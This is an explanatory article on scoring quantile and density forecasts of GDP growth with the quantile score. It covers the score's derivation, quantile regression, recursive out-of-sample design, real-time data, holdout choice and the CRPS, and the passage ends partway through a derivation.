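# Comparing density and quantile forecasts with the quantile score: cumulative out-of-sample scores relative to a benchmark

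## What the quantile score measures

The quantile score measures how well a forecast of a quantile fits the outcome that followed. A quantile forecast is a single number that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Economists and central banks use the score to rank forecasting models. They re-estimate each model as data arrive, score each of its forecasts, and divide its average score by that of a benchmark model. A ratio below 1 favours the model over the benchmark.

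In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used quantile forecasts to judge the risks to global financial stability. Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt* reported one of them, a 5 percent chance that global growth would fall below 0.5 percent a year ahead. Here 0.5 percent is the quantile forecast, q, and 0.05 is the quantile level, τ. If the IMF had published a probability for every possible growth rate, it would have issued a density forecast, from which a reader could take the 5% quantile or any other. Growth below 0.5 percent would be an exceedance, meaning an outcome beyond the quantile forecast. For an upper quantile, such as the 95%, an exceedance is an outcome above the forecast. Economists call a low quantile of GDP growth, usually the 5% or the 10%, growth-at-risk, after value-at-risk, the finance term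 for a quantile.

In *Vulnerable Growth*, the standard reference on growth-at-risk, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found that the lower quantiles of US growth move with financial conditions while the upper quantiles remain stable. Their summary for the New York Fed (2018) explains that when credit tightens, expected growth falls and its volatility rises. Both changes push the lower tail down, but they roughly cancel in the upper tail. A model could therefore forecast average growth reasonably well and still miss most of the change in the risk of a slump, which is a reason to forecast the low quantile separately from the centre.

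### The need for a matching loss

A quantile forecast is hard to judge because nobody observes the quantile itself. If the forecast 5% quantile of growth is 0.5 percent, neither growth of 2 percent nor growth of −1 percent refutes it. Counting how often growth falls below the forecast over many years helps, but uninformative forecasts can pass this test. A forecaster who quotes −50 percent in nineteen years out of twenty and +50 percent in the twentieth will see growth fall below the forecast 5 percent of the time, as a 5% quantile requires.

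Familiar measures of error can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one, as Tilmann Gneiting (2009) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* by simulating a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" who knew the process that generated the prices forecast the mean for each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimises expected absolute error, and in this skewed distribution the median was less than half the mean. When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge quoted the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Forecasts of a 5% quantile should therefore be scored with a loss that is lowest, on average, for the 5% quantile.

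### The formula, by hand

The quantile score of a forecast q at level τ, when the outcome is y, is

QS = (y − q) × (τ − 1) if y is below q,

QS = (y − q) × τ otherwise.

The quantile score is never negative, and it is zero when the outcome equals the forecast. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the outcome, so for GDP growth it is in percentage points.

If a 10% quantile forecast is −2 and growth turns out to be 2, the outcome is 4 points above the forecast and the score is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4. If growth turns out to be −4, the outcome is only 2 points below the forecast, but the score is (−2) × (0.10 − 1) = 1.8, so a miss half as large receives a penalty more than four times as large.

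At the 10% level, each point of distance between the forecast and the outcome carries a penalty of 0.9 when the outcome falls below the forecast and 0.1 when it falls above, a ratio of nine to one. At the 5% level the ratio is nineteen to one. The weights offset frequencies, because outcomes should fall above a 10% quantile nine times as often as below it. They don't reflect a judgement that bad surprises matter more than good ones. At the 90% level the weights are reversed, and outcomes above the forecast carry the larger penalty.

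Lowering the forecast from −2 to −3 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5 if growth is 2, and reduces it from 1.8 to 0.9 if growth is −4. The change worsens the score by 0.1 in the ordinary year and improves it by 0.9 in the bad one, so it improves the average score only if bad years come more often than one in ten. If they come less often, the forecaster should raise the forecast instead. The average score is therefore best when the chance of an outcome below the forecast is exactly 10 percent, which is how the 10% quantile is defined.

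### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected score

The same argument in general form takes three lines. Let Y be the uncertain outcome and F its distribution function, so that F(q) is the probability of an outcome at or below q. The expected score of a forecast q is

(1 − τ) × E[max(q − Y, 0)] + τ × E[max(Y − q, 0)].

Raise q a little. The first expectation grows at the rate F(q), since the gap widens only for outcomes below q. The second shrinks at the rate 1 − F(q). The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is therefore

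(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative is negative while q is below the true quantile and positive once q is above it, so the expected score reaches its minimum where F(q) = τ. The proof assumes a finite mean and nothing about the shape of the distribution. (If F happens to be flat at the height τ, a whole interval of values counts as the quantile and they all share the minimum.)

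F can stand for two things. If it is the forecaster's own belief, the result concerns honesty, because forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the quantile they believe in. F can also be the actual distribution of outcomes given all available information. The result then concerns skill, because over many periods nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who knows that distribution. Under either reading, the better forecast can still score worse in a single period. If growth comes in at −4, a forecaster who said −4 without good reason scores zero, while one who honestly reported −2 scores 1.8.

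For example, if growth follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the 10% quantile to forecast is −0.56.

| Forecast q | Probability of an outcome below q | Expected quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.42 |
| −0.56 (true quantile) | 10% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 |

Even the perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.35, and this would double if the standard deviation of growth doubled, so a score can be judged only against another forecaster's score on the same outcomes. The curve is also rather flat near its minimum. If a forecaster quotes 0 when the true quantile is −0.56, outcomes will fall below the forecast about 16 percent of the time instead of 10. That is a serious error for anyone relying on the stated probability, but it makes the expected score only about 4 percent worse. Forecasts with similar average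 scores can therefore imply very different risks.

The property just derived is called *consistency*. A scoring function is consistent for a quantile if, whatever the distribution of outcomes, no forecast has a lower expected score than the true quantile. It is strictly consistent if only the true quantile attains that minimum. Similarly, a scoring rule for forecasts of whole distributions is *proper* if no forecast distribution has a lower expected score than the true one. Gneiting proved that a consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule, so scoring the 5% quantile of a density forecast is a proper way to score the density. This rule is weak because two densities with the same 5% quantile receive the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Researchers who want to judge the whole density therefore average the score over many quantile levels.

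The quantile score is one of a family of functions consistent for a quantile, but some other summaries of risk have no strictly consistent function. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) recounts that none exists for the variance, and Gneiting proved the same for conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the tail beyond the quantile. Growth-at-risk is a quantile, so outsiders can fairly test a central bank's forecasts of it. If the bank published only its expected growth rate given a bad year, they would have no strictly consistent loss function for evaluating that forecast.

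### The same loss as an estimator

The true quantile minimises the expected score, so a sensible way to estimate a quantile is to minimise the average score in the data. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett used this idea to develop quantile regression in 1978. Ordinary regression estimates a conditional mean by minimising the sum of squared errors. Quantile regression models the quantile as a linear function of predictors, such as current growth and an index of financial conditions, and chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of quantile scores over the estimation sample. With no predictors, it returns the ordinary sample quantile. Bayesian versions assume that the errors follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, as Pfarrhofer (2021) describes in *Tail forecasts of inflation using time-varying parameter quantile regressions*. They use the same loss because the logarithm of that density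 is, up to scale and a constant, the quantile score with its sign reversed.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, noted that earlier authors had proposed the quantile score both for measuring fit within a sample and for measuring forecasts outside it. Within the estimation sample, no other linear formula in the same predictors can have a lower total score than the quantile regression, because the regression's coefficients are chosen to minimize that total. Adding a predictor can therefore never raise the total, even if the predictor is noise. Neither guarantee holds outside the sample, because those outcomes were not used to choose the coefficients. In theory, the estimates do approach the true coefficients as the data accumulate, provided that the model is right and stays right.

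Estimating tail quantiles reliably takes a lot of data. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting*, Stéphane Surprenant (2025) cites a rule of thumb under which conventional methods become doubtful when τ times the number of observations, divided by the number of coefficients, is 15 or less. With 400 monthly observations and four coefficients, the rule casts doubt on every quantile at or below 15%. A 5% quantile would need more than 1,200 observations, or a century of monthly data. Relationships also drift over such long periods, which is why Pfarrhofer's model has coefficients that change over time. The true quantile may also not be linear in the predictors, in which case quantile regression still gives a best linear approximation, in a weighted least-squares sense, to the true quantile over the sample period.

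Surprenant's own experiment shows that quantile regressions can score significantly worse than models that were not fitted by minimising the quantile score. It compared systems of quantile regressions with conventional models of changing volatility on 112 monthly US series, using an average of quantile scores that puts more weight on the tails. One month ahead, the quantile regressions did significantly worse than the volatility models for around 18 percent of the series. At longer horizons that share fell to between 5 and 10 percent, and the quantile regressions beat one of the volatility models in about a quarter of cases.

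### Conventions that change the number

Authors write the quantile score in several ways, and most of the differences are harmless once noticed. Some use α or p instead of τ for the level. Some reverse the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while most of the more recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats them as losses to minimise. Some multiply by 2 so that the score at the median, where τ = 0.5 and both sides carry the same weight, equals the absolute error instead of half of it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) counts absolute error as a quantile score "up to a multiplicative constant". Surprenant includes the 2 in the formula that averages over levels but not in the single score.

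Reversing y and q swaps the tails unless the rest of the formula is adjusted to match. Gneiting writes the difference as forecast minus outcome, the reverse of the order above, but makes that adjustment, so the scores are identical. Surprenant's paper, as printed, does not. Equation 4, for estimation, correctly applies the loss to the outcome minus the fitted quantile, but equation 10, for evaluation, applies the same loss to the forecast minus the outcome. As printed, equation 10 scores a 5% quantile forecast as if it were a forecast of the 95% quantile, so a forecaster could lower the expected score by reporting the 95% quantile as the 5% quantile. The paper also prints the condition for the heavier weight as "u < τ", where u is the difference. The condition should be u < 0, because the printed version gives a negative score when the difference is between zero and τ. These are most likely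 notation errors that are not in the computer code, but a reader who programmed equation 10 as printed would rank models by the wrong tail.

Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report contains a similar error. The inequality in its formula for the score is the reverse of the one in the theorem the formula follows from. Because even careful authors misprint this formula, it is prudent to test any implementation on the two cases worked above, a 10% quantile forecast of −2 with outcomes of 2 and −4.

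| Version of the score | Outcome 2 | Outcome −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, lower is better | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss multiplied by 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Reward, higher is better | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| y and q exchanged, formula not adjusted | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Dividing one model's average score by another's cancels a factor of 2 or a reversed sign, provided both averages use the same version of the score. Exchanging the tails changes the ratio, which can still look plausible.

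## Setting up the recursive out-of-sample exercise

To measure forecasting skill, researchers need outcomes that were not used to fit the models. They keep back the later part of the data, called the holdout, and go through it one date at a time, forecasting from each date as if the later data were not yet known. Each date is a forecast origin, and the number of periods from the origin to the outcome is the horizon, h. The procedure has six steps.

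1. Choose the models, the quantile levels, the horizon and the first estimation sample. The end of that sample is the first forecast origin.
2. Estimate every model, including the benchmark, on the data available at the origin.
3. Forecast the chosen quantiles of the outcome h periods ahead.
4. Store each forecast with its origin, its target date and the version of the data behind it.
5. Add one period of data and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the data run out.
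6. Score each forecast when its outcome becomes available, using the same target dates for every model.

The last condition matters because some periods are much harder to forecast than others. If one model's forecasts start in 2010 and another's in 2005, only the second model's scores include the financial crisis. The first estimation sample can be short. Pfarrhofer began with 50 quarters of inflation, of which only two or three would normally fall below a 5% quantile.

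### The estimation window and the evaluation window

This exercise involves two windows that are easy to confuse. The estimation window contains the observations that researchers use to fit a model at one forecast origin. It expands if they keep all the earlier observations as they add new ones, and it rolls if they drop the oldest observation each time they add one. The evaluation window contains the periods whose scores they average. A cumulative score averages all the scores from the start of the holdout to a given date, so its evaluation window expands even if the estimation window rolls. In papers, "rolling window" usually refers to the estimation window. Some economists use "recursive" only for expanding estimation, but the six steps are the same under either scheme.

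An expanding estimation window provides more data on the tails. About 4 of every 80 quarterly outcomes fall below a 5% quantile, compared with about 10 of every 200. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, note that an expanding window uses the data most efficiently if the environment is stationary, meaning that the underlying relationships do not change. If they do change, old observations pull the estimates towards relationships that no longer hold, and a rolling window discards those observations. Surprenant calls this a difficult balance for anyone forecasting tails, and as a compromise uses a window that expands until it holds 400 months and then rolls.

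Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, compared the two schemes using 60 versions of a quantile forecast of US growth. The versions differed in their predictors, the type of window and its initial length (30, 60 or 90 quarters), and the paper regressed the logarithm of each version's average score on those choices. Rolling estimation was typically associated with significantly worse scores in the lower tail, and with better scores in the upper tail only at the one-quarter horizon. Initial windows of 60 and 90 quarters also tended to score better than 30 in the lower tail. The lower-tail results support expanding estimation for growth-at-risk, though they may reflect the length of the rolling windows more than the rolling itself. One or two outcomes determine a 5% quantile in a 30-quarter window, and even the 90-quarter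 window was about eleven years shorter than Surprenant's.

A rolling window also drops each crisis after a fixed number of quarters. If the window holds 80 quarters, the last quarter of 2008 leaves the sample at the end of 2028, and the estimated 5% quantile may jump then even if the economy has not changed.

### Timing at a four-quarter horizon

Many growth-at-risk studies forecast average growth over the next four quarters. If g is the annualised growth rate of a single quarter, the outcome for an origin t is

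y(t+4) = [g(t+1) + g(t+2) + g(t+3) + g(t+4)] / 4.

At origin t, growth over the next four quarters is not yet known, and neither are the outcomes for the three previous origins. The newest observation available for estimation therefore pairs the predictors of quarter t − 4 with growth over the four quarters up to t. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026), which studies whether the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings help to forecast growth, uses this rule with a first origin of 2007Q4.

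| Origin | Newest predictors in estimation | Newest outcome in estimation | Outcome to forecast | Scores available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007Q4 | 2006Q4 | 2007Q1–2007Q4 | 2008Q1–2008Q4 | 0 |
| 2008Q1 | 2007Q1 | 2007Q2–2008Q1 | 2008Q2–2009Q1 | 0 |
| 2008Q4 | 2007Q4 | 2008Q1–2008Q4 | 2009Q1–2009Q4 | 1 |

The forecast uses the predictors of quarter t, which are four quarters newer than any in the estimation sample. This timing is easy to get wrong in code because researchers often store the data as a table in which each row holds one quarter's predictors and the growth over the following year. If they fit the model on every row up to the origin, the last four rows contain growth that had not yet happened.

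The first score is available a year after the first forecast, and successive outcomes overlap. The outcomes for the origins 2007Q4 and 2008Q1 share three quarters, 2008Q2 to 2008Q4, so a single bad quarter enters four outcomes in a row. If quarterly growth rates were independent with equal variance, outcomes one, two and three quarters apart would have correlations of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The variance of their average would then be about 1 + 2 × (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4 times what it would be without overlap. By this arithmetic, Ortiz and Rodrigo's 70 outcomes, which run to 2026Q1, carry about as much information as 17 or 18 independent ones. They estimate about twenty. Tests of a difference in scores have to allow for the overlap.

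Forecast errors are still correlated when the target is growth in a single quarter a year ahead instead of average growth over the year. A shock in 2008Q3 affects the errors of both the 2008Q4 forecast made in 2007Q4 and the 2009Q1 forecast made in 2008Q1, even though the two outcomes have no quarter in common.

### Data as they stood at the origin

The calendar in the table leaves out publication lags. The first estimate of US GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, so Amburgey and McCracken place their forecast origins on the first day of the second month of each quarter. On 1 February 1988, the latest GDP figure was for the last quarter of 1987, so their "one-quarter-ahead" forecast was for the quarter already under way. Pfarrhofer similarly adjusts the data cut-off for price indices, which appear about a month late. Papers label origins differently, so comparing two of them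 requires checking which quarter "one step ahead" refers to in each.

Statistical agencies also revise published data. A vintage is a data set as it stood on a particular date. The St. Louis Fed (in its ALFRED database) and the Philadelphia Fed archive vintages of US data. Diebold (2020), in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, ranks four designs by how realistically they treat such data. In the least realistic, researchers estimate a model once on the full sample of final data. In the second, they re-estimate it at each origin but still use final data, which is what most growth-at-risk papers mean by a "pseudo-out-of-sample" exercise. The third replaces the final data with the vintage available at each origin. Diebold calls this design "pseudo real time", although many economists regard it as the gold standard. He reserves "real time" for the fourth, in which forecasters made and recorded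 their forecasts at the time.

Diebold points out that researchers who use vintage data still benefit from ideas developed later. An economist who runs a growth-at-risk model from an origin in 2006 uses a method and predictors that became popular only after the financial crisis showed how much financial conditions matter. Forecasts stored at the time avoid this problem, but few series of them are long enough to evaluate. One that Diebold studied is an index of US business conditions that the Philadelphia Fed has published since late 2008. The index plunged after the jobs report of 8 May 2020 and returned to normal only with the report of 5 June, but by late June the recalculated index put the return to growth in early or mid-May. An exercise using the recalculated figures would have made the index appear to have given a signal that nobody had at the time.

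Researchers must also choose which vintage of the outcome to score against. The first release is what policymakers see. Later releases use more complete information, but they may also include changes in definition that no forecaster was trying to predict. Amburgey and McCracken scored against the first release and found similar results with the third estimate and with a 2021 vintage.

Their simulations show that the choice of vintage can matter in principle. They generated growth that depended on a financial predictor and compared quantile regressions with and without that predictor. They scored both models against a first release that differed from the revised figure by a constant amount. When the gap was about 1.1 percentage points, the model with the predictor kept a slight advantage. When it was about 2.2 points, the model without the predictor had the lower expected score at all four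 quantile levels, from 5% to 50%. Revisions that large and always in the same direction are implausible for US GDP, but the result is still a reason to repeat a comparison with a second vintage of the outcome.

### Leakage through indices and tuning

Information from after the origin can also enter a forecast through predictors that look like ordinary data. The most common predictor in growth-at-risk studies is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), which combines 105 financial series and is positive when conditions are tighter than average. The Chicago Fed re-estimates the whole history of the index as data arrive. Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*, warn that smoothing in the re-estimation may let later data affect earlier values, and they build their own index from the data available at each origin. Some components of the NFCI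 are also ratios to GDP, so revised GDP can become part of the predictor used to forecast GDP.

Official vintages of the NFCI go back only to May 2011. To study earlier recessions, Amburgey and McCracken reconstructed 1,220 weekly vintages from 1988 onwards. Their real-time value for 2 June 2000 is 0.51, which would have indicated tight conditions to a forecaster at the time. The 2021 version of the index gives −0.06 for the same week, which is about average.

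The real-time version forecast about as well overall as the later version, which draws on future data, and better in the two years or so before recessions. According to Amburgey and McCracken, this is probably because the later version smooths over turning points. Results are similar for pretrained forecasting models, which developers train once on a large body of data and then apply without re-estimation. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared versions of five such models, fixed at 2000, 2009 or 2023, with versions trained only on data available at each origin. The fixed versions had worse squared error in 52 of 60 comparisons, and none forecast significantly better. Even the 2023 versions, which had the most exposure to later data, were typically worse. Leakage therefore does not always make a model look more accurate, and a reader cannot correct for it by marking down the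 result.

If some leakage of future information is unavoidable, it should favour the benchmark. In *Targeted Financial Conditions Indices and Growth-at-Risk*, Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) recalculated their own indices at every origin but took the benchmark's NFCI from the single 2019Q4 vintage, so any advantage from future information went to the benchmark. Their indices still beat it, and using real-time NFCI vintages instead did not change the overall results.

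Tuning parameters, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, cause the same problem if researchers choose them using holdout scores. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the parameters on earlier outcomes and then keeping them fixed, as Ortiz and Rodrigo did with their penalties, using 92 outcomes ending in 2007Q3. They can also choose the parameters again at each origin from the data available then, as Eguren-Martin and colleagues did with the complexity of their index.

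### Where the holdout starts

Starting the forecasts early gives a long holdout with more recessions, but it leaves little data for the first estimates. Surprenant started in January 1980 to include six US recessions in the holdout. The NFCI begins in 1971, so the first forecasts used about nine years of data.

In tail comparisons, the start date of the holdout can determine which model scores better. Suppose that the benchmark scores 0.40 and the candidate 0.42 in an ordinary quarter, while in each of four recession quarters the benchmark scores 3 and the candidate 2. Over 40 quarters that include the recession, the ratio of the candidate's average score to the benchmark's is 0.88. If the holdout starts just after the recession, the ratio is 1.05.

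Amburgey and McCracken found a case of this in forecasts of the 5% quantile with a recession somewhere between the origin and the target date. Adding the 2021 version of the NFCI to a model with only past growth made these forecasts worse at every horizon from one to twelve quarters. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the 1990–91 recession. When they dropped the origins before 1992, the NFCI improved the forecasts at horizons of one, two and four quarters.

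Hansen and Timmermann worked out what happens if researchers try many start dates and report the best result. They applied a test that should wrongly find an improvement 5 percent of the time to a model with one superfluous predictor. Searching every start date between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the sample raised the rate of false findings to about 15 percent. The risk was greatest for late start dates, which leave a short holdout. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent raised the rate above 10 percent. A researcher who searches the whole range needs a smallest p-value below 1.3 percent to claim significance at the 5 percent level.

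They then applied this standard to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap between the yields on lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds seemed to predict returns if the holdout started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it started earlier or later. The lowest p-value was 0.034, but after the correction for searching, the result was not significant even at the 10 percent level. The result for the dividend yield remained clearly significant after the same correction. These calculations use squared errors, so the exact percentages do not carry over to quantile scores. The danger is probably no smaller with quantile scores, since a few bad quarters account for so much of the total.

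Researchers can guard against such searching by fixing the design before they see any results. Ortiz and Rodrigo recorded their measures, benchmarks, penalties, holdout and tests in dated documents before generating any forecasts. They reported every planned test, including one that failed, and labelled everything they added later. These steps prevent researchers from choosing among results, but a researcher who fixes a holdout in 2026 already knows the history of the period, including when the recessions occurred.

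### The pandemic quarters

In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP shrank at an annualised rate of roughly 30 percent. A 5% quantile forecast of −2 percent would have scored 28 × 0.95 = 26.6. The same forecast scores 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in a quarter with 2 percent growth, so the 2020 quarter adds as much to the average score as 133 quarters like that.

In estimation, by contrast, moving an outcome that is already below a quantile regression's line further down does not change the coefficients, so growth of −30 percent affects the fit no more than growth of −10 percent would. But if current growth is also a predictor, a value of −30 percent can tilt the whole line and produce an absurd forecast from that origin. Models that estimate a variance are sensitive to extreme outcomes as well as extreme predictors. Dropping the quarter from estimation therefore alters some models more than others, and researchers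 should decide whether to do so separately from whether to drop it from the score.

The studies above treated the pandemic differently. Amburgey and McCracken left it out of their formal evaluation but included it in their plot of the running total of score differences. In the lower tail, the models with the NFCI steadily built up a lead over the model without it, and then lost ground steeply. Eguren-Martin and colleagues ended their main holdout in 2019Q4 and put the longer one in an appendix. Ortiz and Rodrigo kept the pandemic in both estimation and scoring, and repeated the scoring without three of their 70 outcomes. Adding the NFCI to their benchmark of 123 economic series reduced the total score by 0.7 percent with those three outcomes and by 1.8 percent without them.

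Researchers should report the comparison both with and without the pandemic quarters. There is a fair argument for excluding them, since no financial indicator could have signalled a virus, and one quarter should not determine the result of a comparison that covers decades. But a central bank that relied on the forecasts would have lived through that quarter too, and extreme outcomes are the reason for forecasting a low quantile. When researchers exclude dates, they should exclude the same ones for every model and state whether they did so in estimation, scoring or both.

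The choice of which dates to drop also needs care when outcomes cover four quarters. Ortiz and Rodrigo dropped the outcomes ending in 2020Q1, 2020Q2 and 2020Q3. The outcomes ending in 2020Q4 and 2021Q1 still include the 2020Q2 collapse, but the rebound in 2020Q3 offsets it. The outcome ending in 2021Q2 includes the rebound but not the collapse, so it remains in the sample as an extreme value in the upper tail.

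## Extracting quantiles and scoring a whole distribution

The models in a comparison rarely produce forecasts in the same form. A quantile regression gives one number for each quantile level the researcher estimates, while other models give a formula for the whole distribution or thousands of simulated outcomes. The researcher has to obtain the same quantile from each model before comparing their scores.

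### Reading a quantile from each kind of model

If a model's forecast distribution has a formula, the researcher inverts its distribution function to get the quantiles. The 5% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 has a 5% quantile of −1.29.

Models with changing volatility usually have no such formula. Manzan, in *Forecasting the distribution of economic variables in a data-rich environment*, compared quantile regressions with an autoregression that has changing volatility, estimated by Bayesian simulation. To forecast from such a model, a researcher draws a set of parameters, simulates shocks up to the target date, records the outcome, and repeats this many times. Sorting the outcomes then gives every quantile. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*,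 a study of Thai inflation, typically kept 5,000 draws, so the 5% quantile is roughly the 250th lowest. With 5,000 independent draws from the normal distribution above, simulation gives the 5% quantile a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. The error is larger if successive draws are correlated, as they usually are in Bayesian simulation.

Quantile regression needs no conversion, because its fitted value at the forecast origin is already the quantile forecast.

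In papers that use Bayesian models, "the 5% quantile" can mean either of two numbers. Suppose that growth has a standard deviation of 2 around an uncertain mean, and that the forecaster's belief about the mean is normal, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Each possible mean gives a different 5% quantile, and the median of those quantiles is −1.29. The predictive distribution also includes the uncertainty about the mean, so its standard deviation is √(4 + 1) = 2.24 and its 5% quantile is −1.68. If the forecaster's beliefs are right, growth will fall below −1.29 about 7 percent of the time, so the forecast to score is −1.68.

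The distinction matters most when one model in the comparison is a Bayesian quantile regression. Its asymmetric Laplace distribution is used to estimate one quantile and doesn't describe growth, so simulating outcomes from it would make little sense. Researchers often report the mean or median of the estimated quantile instead, which leaves out parameter uncertainty that a rival model's predictive quantile includes. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, avoided this by turning each parameter draw into a full distribution and pooling the results, which gave a million simulated outcomes for each forecast.

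### Crossing quantiles

Researchers usually estimate each quantile regression separately, so the estimated quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Suppose the estimated 5% quantile of growth is −1 − 2x and the 10% quantile is −0.5 − x, where x is an index of financial conditions. When x is 0, the 5% quantile is −1 and the 10% quantile is −0.5. When conditions are loose and x is −1, the 5% quantile is 1 and the 10% quantile is 0.5, which is impossible because growth cannot be less likely to fall below 1 than below 0.5. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but this matters in practice only if they cross within the range of the data.

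The standard repair is to sort the forecasts at each origin and assign them to the quantile levels in ascending order. In the example, 0.5 becomes the 5% quantile and 1 the 10% quantile. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, proved that the sorted curve, taken over all levels, is never further from the true quantile curve than the original. This holds for any estimator and sample size. Manzan sorted the quantiles of every model, and Mitchell and colleagues sorted theirs where necessary.

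Sorting also improves the total quantile score, whatever the outcome. The score equals τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0), and swapping two forecasts changes only the sum of the first terms. If the forecast at level τ₁ exceeds the forecast at a higher level τ₂ by an amount d, swapping them reduces the sum of the two scores by (τ₂ − τ₁) × d. In the example, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

Neither guarantee applies to the score at a single level. If growth turns out to be 2, sorting raises the 5% score from 0.05 to 0.075 and lowers the 10% score from 0.15 to 0.10. The sorted 5% forecast also depends on which other levels the researcher estimated, because sorting can only correct crossings among those levels. Researchers who report only the 5% score should therefore say whether they sorted the quantiles, and over which levels. Frequent crossing can also be a sign of a misspecified model. According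 to Chernozhukov and colleagues, crossing can come from estimation error alone, but if it would persist with unlimited data, the model is misspecified. In that case, they recommend a more flexible formula over relying on sorting.

### From a few quantiles to a density

Some users need the whole distribution, for instance to calculate the chance of a recession. The usual method comes from *Vulnerable Growth*, and the IMF has adopted it. The researcher estimates the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles, then finds the skewed-t distribution that minimizes the sum of squared distances between its quantiles and the estimated ones. The skewed-t is a bell curve with four parameters, which set its location, scale, tail fatness and asymmetry, so four quantiles are just enough to determine it.

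The fitting step changes which forecast is scored. A 10% quantile taken from the skewed-t comes from the assumed shape and the four other quantiles, not from a regression at the 10% level. Even at the 5% level, the fitted value can differ from the regression's forecast if no skewed-t passes through all four points. The "quantile regression" benchmarks in two papers may therefore be different forecasts. Small coding choices can also matter. Mitchell and colleagues found that the original program evaluates the skewed-t only for growth between −15 and 10 percent, and that an exact calculation gives far more extreme values for the higher moments, which describe asymmetry and tail fatness.

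Their alternative assumes much less about the shape and spreads probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. With 19 levels from 5% to 95% and 1,000 simulated outcomes, it places 50 outcomes at random in each gap. Beyond the outermost levels, it uses a normal curve that passes through the last two quantiles on that side. If the 5% and 10% quantiles are −2 and −1, that curve has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.75, and it puts the 1% quantile at about −3.9. The extreme tail still depends on an assumption, although replacing the normal curve with two others made little difference in their application.

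Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on samples of 100 and 1,000 observations from five known distributions, three with one peak, one with two peaks and one with three. They measured fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the estimated and true densities are identical. The figures below are for the versions without Bayesian estimation.

| True distribution | Skewed-t, 100 obs. | Even spreading, 100 obs. | Skewed-t, 1,000 obs. | Even spreading, 1,000 obs. |
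|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negatively skewed | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed with fat tails | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two peaks | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Three peaks | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

When the true distribution has two or three peaks, more data do not help the skewed-t, because it can have only one. With a single peak the methods are about equal, though the Bayesian version of even spreading did slightly worse than the skewed-t in small samples, at 0.04 to 0.05. Even spreading was markedly less accurate with 4 quantile levels than with 19, because the gaps were too wide, and also less accurate with 99, because the extreme quantiles were noisy. The simulations had no predictors, so the estimated quantiles were sample quantiles, which cannot cross. This makes the simulations an easier test than forecasting growth.

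On actual US growth from 1993 to 2015, the choice of method made little difference to the average score. With financial conditions and past growth as predictors, the even-spreading method beat the skewed-t by only 1 or 2 percent on a score for the whole distribution, which was not a statistically significant difference. In 2008, however, even spreading produced densities with several peaks, while the skewed-t produced densities with a single long tail. Such episodes are too rare and brief to have much effect on a 23-year average.

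### The CRPS as an average of quantile scores

The score in that last comparison was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, the most common way to extend the quantile score to a whole distribution. For a forecast distribution function F and an outcome y, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if z is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would give a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at y, and the CRPS adds up the squared gaps between that function and F. It is also exactly twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels:

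CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QS(τ) dτ.

To see why, we can write the quantile score as an integral over the points z between the forecast quantile and the outcome. Each point has weight 1 − τ if the outcome is below the quantile and τ if it is above. We then fix one point z and add up its weights over all levels τ.

- If z is above the outcome, it lies between the outcome and every quantile higher than z. Those quantiles have levels above F(z), so the total charge is ∫ (1 − τ) dτ from F(z) to 1, which equals (1 − F(z))² / 2.
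- If z is below the outcome, it lies between the outcome and every quantile lower than z. Those have levels below F(z), so the total charge is ∫ τ dτ from 0 to F(z), which equals F(z)² / 2.

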